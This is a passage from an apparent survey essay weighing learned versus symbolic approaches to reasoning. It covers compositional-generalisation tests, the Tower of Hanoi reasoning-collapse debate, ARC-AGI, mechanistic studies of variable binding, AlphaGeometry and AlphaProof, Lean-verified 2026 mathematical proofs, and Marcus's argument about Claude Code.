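One of their objections to networks concerned memory. One can add tape to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, without altering the machine. In a network, they argued, adding memory means adding units, which changes how everything is connected. An LLM that writes intermediate steps avoids this problem, because the text grows while the weights stay the same. The text also consists of discrete symbols that last until removed and that the model can read back, much as Newell and Simon required. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, but computers have limited memory too. Such a model could be called a learned system that has acquired a symbolic method or a symbol system whose rules are learned, and the theorems are true under either description.

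In practice, a symbolic program that updates the cups still makes the same correct move every time, while a model's written steps are only very likely to be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it is free of errors about 90% of the time. Training can make each step more accurate, and a model can check its own work, as people do. For long enough chains, though, a calculator or proof checker that doesn't make such errors is worth having, and this is the symbolic side's strongest theoretical argument for combining models with symbolic tools.

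## Controlled experiments on rule-following and abstract reasoning

If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, a network with no built-in structure should have trouble with new combinations of words it was trained on. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained networks on a toy language called SCAN, which has thirteen words and about 20,000 commands. For example, "walk twice" stands for the actions WALK WALK, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping.

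### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were the standard choice before transformers. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In a harder test, the training commands combined "walk", "run" and "look" with the other words in every possible way, but included "jump" only on its own. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. After training on commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network got only about a fifth of those that take more right.

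A network trained on "jump" only as an isolated command has little basis for treating it as a verb like "walk". People have years of experience with languages in which new verbs behave like old ones. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, "Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network", Lake and Baroni gave a network some experience of this kind by training a small standard transformer on a long series of tiny languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each language, the network was given a few commands with their meanings and then had to interpret new commands. Memorising what a word meant was useless, because it meant something else in the next language. The network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from examples and recombining them.

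Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 people on an invented language of nonsense words and coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, "lug fep" should mean three of whatever "lug" means. People's answers followed the language's grammar 80.7% of the time, and the network's 82.4%. The network also made mistakes like people's, which is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included human-style mistakes in its training.

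The same method almost eliminated the errors on SCAN's "jump" commands. So a standard network can learn to handle new combinations systematically if its training rewards doing so, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is not a reason to build in extra structure for this purpose. However, a symbolic program generated all the practice languages, which Marcus would count as a contribution from symbolic AI. The method also failed completely on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, and length was an obstacle in the most widely discussed reasoning experiment of 2025 too.

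### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. Because the rules stay the same as disks are added, the puzzle can test whether a solver that knows the rules can also apply them many times.

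*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

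On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond some size the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers then put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

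In a widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and according to The Decoder, an AI news site, Lawsen meant it as a joke and it contains many mistakes. Its main objections can still be checked one by one.

One explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is that models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. But most models failed before reaching nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain those failures. Lawsen's other explanation is that models cut the list of moves short because of its length, and one model did write that it was stopping for this reason.

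*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether long answers caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they began to fail at four disks and often repeated legal moves endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) let a model see the new position after each move before choosing the next, but this did not delay the collapse either. Long answers therefore explain at most part of the problem.

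Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple's researchers counted every failure against the models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

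The mistake doesn't affect the smaller cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves, but was almost perfect at a 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the failure would be evidence of imitation. Another possible reason is that River Crossing needs search, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

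*A collapse from small errors.* *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a less dramatic account of the Tower of Hanoi result. Its experiment asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels scrambled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way one would expect if small random errors accumulated. If a model has the same chance of getting each move right, whatever the number of disks, its chance of solving the whole puzzle looks like this:

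| Disks | Moves | Solved, at 99% per move | Solved, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

At 99% accuracy per move, the model seems to lose its ability to reason somewhere between five and eight disks, even though it still chooses each move the same way. This would also explain why the written procedure didn't help, since a model that already knows the procedure but slips while carrying it out gains nothing from reading it again. But a constant error rate would not explain, except by chance, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

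The table also matters for a later study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which extended the method to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers again found abrupt drops, and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because genuine reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own formula for the chance of success implies that a system that applies the right rule with a small error rate will also show an abrupt drop when each step up in size doubles the number of moves. The shape of the curve therefore isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

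The reasoning text is more informative. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examined how Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking problems, one of Apple's four puzzle types. The model used its written reasoning as working memory for a depth-first search, following one chain of blocks to its end to find what had to move first. The amount of text grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the model still did well when the problem was disguised. Without an attached search program, it did something close to what Newell and Simon meant by heuristic search.

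None of these experiments shows that the models reason below human level. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats Apple's paper as a serious setback for LLMs but concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answers that people invented computers for exactly such jobs. That is a good argument for giving a model a computer, which several researchers have tried.

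### Running code instead of writing out the steps

Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, and the models may have memorized the program, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided this problem with randomly generated tasks. In these tasks, a hidden function takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns 0 or 1. The function is a list of terms, each with a switch and three of twelve input digits. A term counts as 1 only if its switch and all three digits are 1, and the function returns 1 if an odd number of terms count as 1. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 new examples,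 and has to name the three digits in the next term from 220 possible combinations.

For each example, the model must work out the effect of all the known terms and remove it. What remains reveals the new term. With 127 known terms, about half switched on in any example, this takes roughly 2,000 small checks. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of known terms, and an ordinary program can find the answer quickly.

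Koplow and colleagues gave the task to two models from 2026, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more attempts by Sol with 255 terms ended in server errors.) The models solved the short version without help and wrote programs that solved the long one, so they could evidently do the reasoning, but they couldn't carry out thousands of exact steps in their own text.

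Another experiment, on smaller Qwen models, supports this reading. After a model had solved one step with code, Koplow and colleagues left the working program visible but no longer let the model run it. On the next step, the model did no better than guessing, even with three chances to revise its answer.

This is clear evidence that an external symbolic tool can turn near-total failure into near-total success. It also shows that the best models of mid-2026 still had the problem in this type of task. It may not show that human-level reasoning needs such a tool. The experiment had no human comparison, but hardly anyone could do 2,000 such checks in their head, and few would get them all right on paper.

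### Discovering a rule from a few examples

All the puzzles so far give the solver either the rules or the form of the answer. In the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver has to infer the rule. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. For example, every shape might move down until it hits something, or the largest shape might change colour. The solver then has to apply the same change to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule, and the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness.

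Tasks in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, often combine several rules. When it came out in March 2025, plain LLMs scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, said in the announcement that each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts (quoted in Willison, 2025). This doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them.

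The tests are useful here because very different kinds of system have taken them. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and people can read every step of the result. It scores each candidate program by its errors and its length, so a program that lists every pixel would reproduce the examples perfectly but lose to a shorter one that encodes the rule. The search is evolutionary, meaning that it varies the better candidates and tries them again, and hand-written pattern detectors suggest where to look.

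AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It runs in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, whose scores ARC Prize lists as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per task. They also combined AlexNot with the winning entry, a neural solver called NVARC, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

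| System | Method | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC | Neural network | 24.0% | Private, 2025 contest |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Hidden, contest leaderboard |
| Poetiq | LLM that writes and repairs programs | 54% | Hidden, verified by ARC Prize |

These scores come from different sets of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* explains that the sets were matched for difficulty, so a result on one should predict the result on another. But developers can study the public tasks while they improve their programs, and only ARC Prize can study the private ones. The difference between 31.53% and 24.0% doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution, because the contest uses different hidden tasks for its running leaderboard and its final ranking. Case and Danger's result shows that some of this ability needs no learning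 from data and can be very cheap, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

LLMs improved much faster. IntuitionLabs reports that a system by the company Poetiq reached a verified 54% in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an LLM writes a program for each task, and the system runs the program, checks the output, corrects errors and combines several independent runs. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

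Poetiq's system and AlexNot both search for a program that fits the examples, and both need an interpreter to test candidates. AlexNot generates candidates by trying variations, with some help from hand-written hints, while Poetiq's LLM uses what it has learned to make good guesses from the start. The scores suggest that, with rules alone, generating good candidates is harder than testing them. This fits Sutton's view of hand-built knowledge, though one of the strongest designs still uses symbolic execution.

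### How much data a rule takes

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, a 2019 paper by Jiayuan Mao and colleagues, used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, balls and cylinders with questions such as whether there is a rubber object behind the green cube. The network in the paper's comparison needed 700,000 examples, whereas a person needs two to six for an ARC task.

Mao's system uses one network to find the objects in a picture and turn each into a vector. Another network translates the question into a short program, which might select the green cube, find the objects behind it, keep the rubber ones, and report whether any are left. A symbolic executor then runs the program on the object vectors to produce the answer. The system learns what "green" and "rubber" look like only from whether its answers are right.

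With all the training data, the best purely neural systems were as accurate as Mao's hybrid. With a tenth of the pictures, which was enough for the hybrid, a leading neural system's accuracy fell to roughly two thirds. The symbolic part therefore greatly reduced the data needed but wasn't necessary to reach the final accuracy. This supports the claim that symbols make learning practical, but not the claim that reasoning is impossible without them.

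The hybrid needed fewer training examples because people had given it operations such as "select", "find behind" and "report whether any are left", which the neural network had to learn from examples. A program with the same kind of operations had also generated the questions in CLEVR. For an ordinary question about an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the right list of operations beforehand. Mao told Scientific American that she later built a similar system, which beat a neural one at guiding a robot among unfamiliar objects while it washed dishes or made tea. Those tasks are a step closer to everyday conditions.

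Built-in structure can also help systems solve larger problems than the ones they learned on. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, cite hybrids that learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones. They also cite a hybrid that learned the best moves for the Tower of Hanoi with few disks and then outperformed neural networks on versions with more disks. They call these results encouraging but limited to structured settings.

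A system that combines a neural network with symbolic rules can satisfy a rule without learning what it was meant to learn. Suppose a network sees three handwritten digits, and the only feedback is that the first two must add up to the third. It can label every picture 0 and always satisfy the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0, without learning anything about digits. A symbolic rule therefore reduces the data needed only if the examples also determine what its symbols refer to.

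### Which simple questions still go wrong

By late 2026 the leading models were so good at short problems that researchers had to look hard for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model got wrong. Some are text-only tasks, such as reversing a string or following an instruction to avoid a certain word. Others ask about a picture, such as how many mugs have no steam or where an arrow points. The models had to answer without tools.

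The questions come in families of four close variants. The strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, at 92.4%.

If Astra's errors had been random, its 97.8% accuracy on single answers would have produced a strict score of only about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power). Its actual strict score is much higher because it kept failing the same few questions and almost never failed the others. This pattern suggests specific gaps, unlike the accumulating errors in the Tower of Hanoi.

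Most of those gaps involve visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The main errors were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. On the text questions about arithmetic, sorting and rule-following, Astra's strict score was 98.3%, and two Gemini 4 models reached 97.5%. A symbolic component would be the obvious remedy for errors on these tasks, but the best models made few.

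They did need to write out their reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one of those two, Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on these tasks dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks dropped only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The theory of transformers predicts this kind of difference, because written steps add sequential computation, which doesn't help a model that has misread a picture.

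Some errors look like failures to reason. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known riddle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Small models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one, which a symbolic program would not do if it had received the question correctly.

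People and models found different tasks hard. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did very well at counting objects, where the models were weak. On the questions in the final exam, individuals working without a calculator were right 90.8% of the time. That figure overstates people's accuracy, since Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The selection also put the models at a disadvantage, because every question had to be one that an earlier model failed. Nobody measured people on the strict score, so the exam doesn't show whether people are more consistent than the models. It also has few questions on some topics, with only two families of questions on logical deduction.

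The pattern matters more than the totals for the dispute about symbols. Perception errors are a weakness of the learned part of any system, and a logic engine given the wrong number of mugs will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Variables that nobody built in

A network that scores well on rule-following tests might have learned something like a rule with variables, or a large number of special cases. Researchers can find out which by changing the network's internal activity and seeing how this affects its answers.

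Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it patterns such as ABA and ABB, the same kind that Marcus had used with babies. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and asked whether some of them represent a role ("the first word") separately from the word that fills it. The logic of such an intervention is easiest to see with made-up words:

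1. Show the model two examples of ABA and an unfinished third: "mo ti mo, ka lu ka, fe so". The next word should be "fe", because it came first. Record the activity of the heads in question.
2. Show it ABB, with the last two words in the other order: "mo ti ti, ka lu lu, so fe". The next word should again be "fe", this time because it came second.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activity of those heads with the recording from the first.
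4. Read the answer. If the heads carry the word "fe", the answer is still "fe". If they carry the instruction to repeat the first word, the answer changes to "so".

Because the correct word is the same in both prompts, only a representation of the role can produce "so". A correlation between the heads' activity and the pattern would be weaker evidence, since the model might not use that activity.

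Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn words into variables based on how the words relate to one another. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict which variable comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that belongs to that variable. This is quite similar to how the symbolic program in the height puzzle matches X, Y and Z to names, applies its rule and puts the names back.

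Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a mechanism for variable binding develop during training. They trained a transformer from scratch on short programs in which one variable gets a number, another gets the value of the first, and so on for up to four steps, with other chains mixed in as distractions. To find a variable's value, the network has to follow the right chain back to its number. At first it guessed numbers at random, then it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chains systematically, keeping track of the bindings from layer to layer.

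*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks on patterns like those in the Llama study to test what moves them from the shortcut to a symbolic mechanism. With few words and few rules, the networks first found a solution based on simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training. More varied data helped them make this shift, but building helpful assumptions into the architecture did not.

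That last result favours the learning side, because the old argument against it was that a system needs operations over variables from the start. It also makes sense of the earlier experiments, in which Marcus's network saw only even numbers and SCAN's networks saw "jump" in one setting. The 2023 network, by contrast, practised on many languages and learned to recombine words.

Some evidence also supports the symbolic side. When researchers examined the inside of networks that generalise, they found something that works like variables. If this holds more widely, Marcus was right that reasoning involves such mechanisms but wrong that they have to be built in. The evidence so far comes from artificial patterns and miniature programs, which are symbolic tasks to begin with, and from one mid-sized LLM. Nobody has shown how much a frontier model relies on such mechanisms when it reasons about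 a contract or a medical case.

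## Working systems that combine learned models with symbolic tools

Engineers who build a system from separate parts can remove one and measure the difference. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) did this with AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo whose network proposes moves while a search program explores the promising ones. They report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the full system had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win a game, while the same network without search had a rating of 3,055. That gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the network alone. Even so, the network alone was rated only slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion.

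The learned network alone played at roughly a professional level, and adding search made it superhuman. If the standard is human-level play, that favours the learned side. But the network had trained on the results of its own searches, and without search to learn from, it might have been much weaker.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, proves geometry theorems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the system with a simple theorem, that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, then its angles at B and C are equal.

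1. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the premises until it can derive nothing new. Suppose that it doesn't reach the conclusion.
2. A neural network reads the problem and proposes an extra point, D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine starts again with D in the diagram. BD equals DC, and AD is a side of both smaller triangles, so those triangles have the same three side lengths. Their angles at B and C must therefore be equal.
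4. If the engine is still stuck, the network adds another point.

The network only chooses constructions, and the engine makes all the deductions. The network is needed because the engine can derive facts only about points that already exist, and there is no limit to the points that could be added.

The symbolic engine also helped make the training data, a use of symbols that Scientific American singles out. The researchers generated random diagrams, used the engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points it depended on. If a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. The network learned from about 100 million of these theorems and proofs, 9 million of which included such points, and from no human proofs.

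Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 30 problems from past Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The AlphaGeometry paper estimates that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 problems. Without its trained network, AlphaGeometry solves 11 fewer problems. The paper doesn't report a result for the network without the symbolic engine, since the network learned to work with the engine. GPT-4's result is a poor substitute for that test because GPT-4 was a general model from 2023.

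The network turned out to be replaceable. In *Wu's Method Can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined a deduction engine with an algebraic procedure from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, without any learned component. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) solved 28, using hand-written heuristics to choose the auxiliary points. These results are some evidence against the bitter lesson, though the subject is narrow and its rules have been known since antiquity. The 2025 Olympiad later showed that the deduction engine could also be replaced.

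### AlphaProof

A special-purpose engine suits geometry but not other Olympiad problems. For algebra and number theory, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which uses the proof checker Lean. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. If a user enters the command for induction, for example, Lean returns the two statements that remain to be proved, or an error if the command doesn't apply.

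Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It works like this:

1. Someone states the problem in Lean's language.
2. A network reads what remains to be proved, proposes several tactics and estimates how far away the end of the proof is.
3. Lean carries out each tactic. It rejects the invalid ones and returns the new goals for the others.
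4. A search program, similar to the one in AlphaGo Zero, follows the most promising branches until no goals are left.

Lean also supplied the reward for training. An LLM translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it. Even a badly translated problem can still be useful for training, because the network can learn from a correct proof of a different problem. For the hardest problems, the system also generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again.

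At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

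AlphaProof relies on its network to guide its search through endless tactics, and on Lean for the steps of that search and the reward used in training. Researchers therefore can't sensibly test the finished system by removing either part, but they can train a different system that never had a proof checker.

### The 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an LLM had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score of 35 points. The models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. One of the five was a geometry problem, which the models solved without a deduction engine. GPT-4 had earlier failed to solve any such problem.

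OpenAI stated that its model had no tools and no internet access. Google described its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, as working in natural language from start to finish, which rules out translation into Lean, but didn't say in its announcement whether the model could run code. Three former medallists graded the proofs from OpenAI's model, and official IMO graders graded those from Google's. Both models explored many lines of thought before answering. Neither company published its training data, and Google mentioned using theorem-proving data, so symbolic programs may have contributed to the training of either model.

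*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a method in which a model writes a solution, is told to grade it strictly and list the errors, and then revises it. The loop ends when a solution has passed several gradings in a row. With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and picked the best, they scored between 21% and 38%. The improvement came from the checking, which was done by an LLM reading English rather than by a symbolic tool.

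Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that uses the proof checker Lean, did equally well that summer, solving five problems with verified proofs. All of these systems failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem about covering a large grid with tiles. The equal scores suggest that human-level proof doesn't depend on a symbolic checker for problems of this size. But when Lean has verified a proof, nobody has to trust a grader's judgment that it is correct.

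### The proofs of 2026

Unlike contest problems, the research problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had no known answers, and their solutions don't fit on a few pages. All three of the most famous results of that autumn involve Lean, but its role in finding them is less clear than its role in verifying them.

**Navier–Stokes with an outside force.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported in September that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy", because Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic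 had been working on closely related problems.

The group of agents that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model running at once. They could exchange messages, read a stored copy of the web, and run code. People asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The agents had just solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI put that solution into their instructions.

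The agents produced a proof after about 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to translate the finished proof into Lean and verify it. The agents could run code, so they might also have used Lean while working on the proof, but OpenAI's account doesn't report whether they did or what they used code for.

The system wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, which suggests that the learned model did much of the work. Willison (2026) calculates that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't repeat the search without code, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

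**Navier–Stokes without a force.** On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version without a force as the one many mathematicians regard as the real problem. The two had worked on such questions for almost a year, with constant help from Claude and Codex.

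The proof here is incomplete without a conventional numerical calculation, which the two mathematicians had not yet released the next day, according to Faisal. In a November survey of these results, Terence Tao notes that the proof also has a computer-checkable version. It isn't publicly known whether Lean helped find the argument. In September, Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a related result because its Lean verification was unfinished, which suggests that verification came towards the end in their work, too.

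On the same day, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages.

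The main idea seems to have come from a conversation in ordinary mathematical language. An older method proves a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis using polynomials that vanish many times at chosen points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate the effect with a long chain of constructions from another part of number theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's contrast between these months of expert guidance and the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

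Nobody has published an account of how much Lean influenced the work, but Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and 17 million lines in six weeks would be about 400,000 a day. No person could have found the errors in that much text, so Lean's error messages very probably shaped the details of the proof, though they may not have influenced the main idea.

Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small core program, can confirm that every step follows from fixed logical rules. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all the files of the finished proof, replayed them through the kernel, and had a second kernel, written independently by other programmers, check nearly 1.5 million declarations. These checks found no errors. The Lean community reported "full confidence" in the proof within a day of its release.

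Without the checker, mathematicians would have a quarter of a million pages that not even Alpöge claims to have mastered. They could argue about the ideas, but they couldn't know for years whether the proof was right. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. By contrast, when an earlier version of Claude improved a bound related to the hypothesis in August, it wrote a paper that two mathematicians at Anthropic could validate themselves (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Claude also supplied a formal proof, but people's confidence in the result didn't depend on it alone.

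Lean could not check whether the formal statement in the Riemann proof means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. People checked this by reading the definitions, as Maier describes. The definitions were short and already in Lean's public library. For a contract or a medical guideline, somebody would have to write the definitions first.

These proofs weaken the claim that learned systems can't reason well through long arguments. They also weaken the claim that symbolic programs are obsolete, since the longest proofs would be nearly useless without a program to check them. Mathematicians worked without proof checkers for more than two thousand years by reading one another's proofs. By that standard, a checker isn't part of human-level reasoning, but it becomes necessary in practice when a proof is too long for people to read.

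### Claude Code and ordinary software

Far more people use coding agents than theorem provers. Claude Code reads a programmer's files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the results, with an LLM choosing most of the steps. In April 2026, after its source code leaked, Marcus argued that Claude Code was the biggest advance in AI since the LLM and that it proved the case for neurosymbolic AI.

Marcus bases his argument on print.ts, a 3,167-line file at the centre of Claude Code. The file is conventional code with 486 branch points, nested up to twelve deep. He reasons that Anthropic wrote this part by hand because LLMs, though supposedly good at matching patterns, are too erratic when a pattern has to be right every time. In his view, the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised the result instantly. He concludes that adding small amounts of symbolic AI can achieve more than making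 models bigger.

One objection is that this describes nearly all software. A web browser has many more branch points, and nobody calls it symbolic AI. The program around a model has to display text, ask for permission, handle lost connections and stop when the user presses a key, and people ordinarily write such programs with if-then conditions. One of Marcus's readers commented that developers had wrapped simple text-matching filters around GPT-3 years earlier. Marcus seems willing to count such filters. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* says that GPT-4 probably doesn't qualify as a pure LLM, because he suspects it had filters. But if a filter for rude words is enough, the label doesn't depend on how a system reasons.

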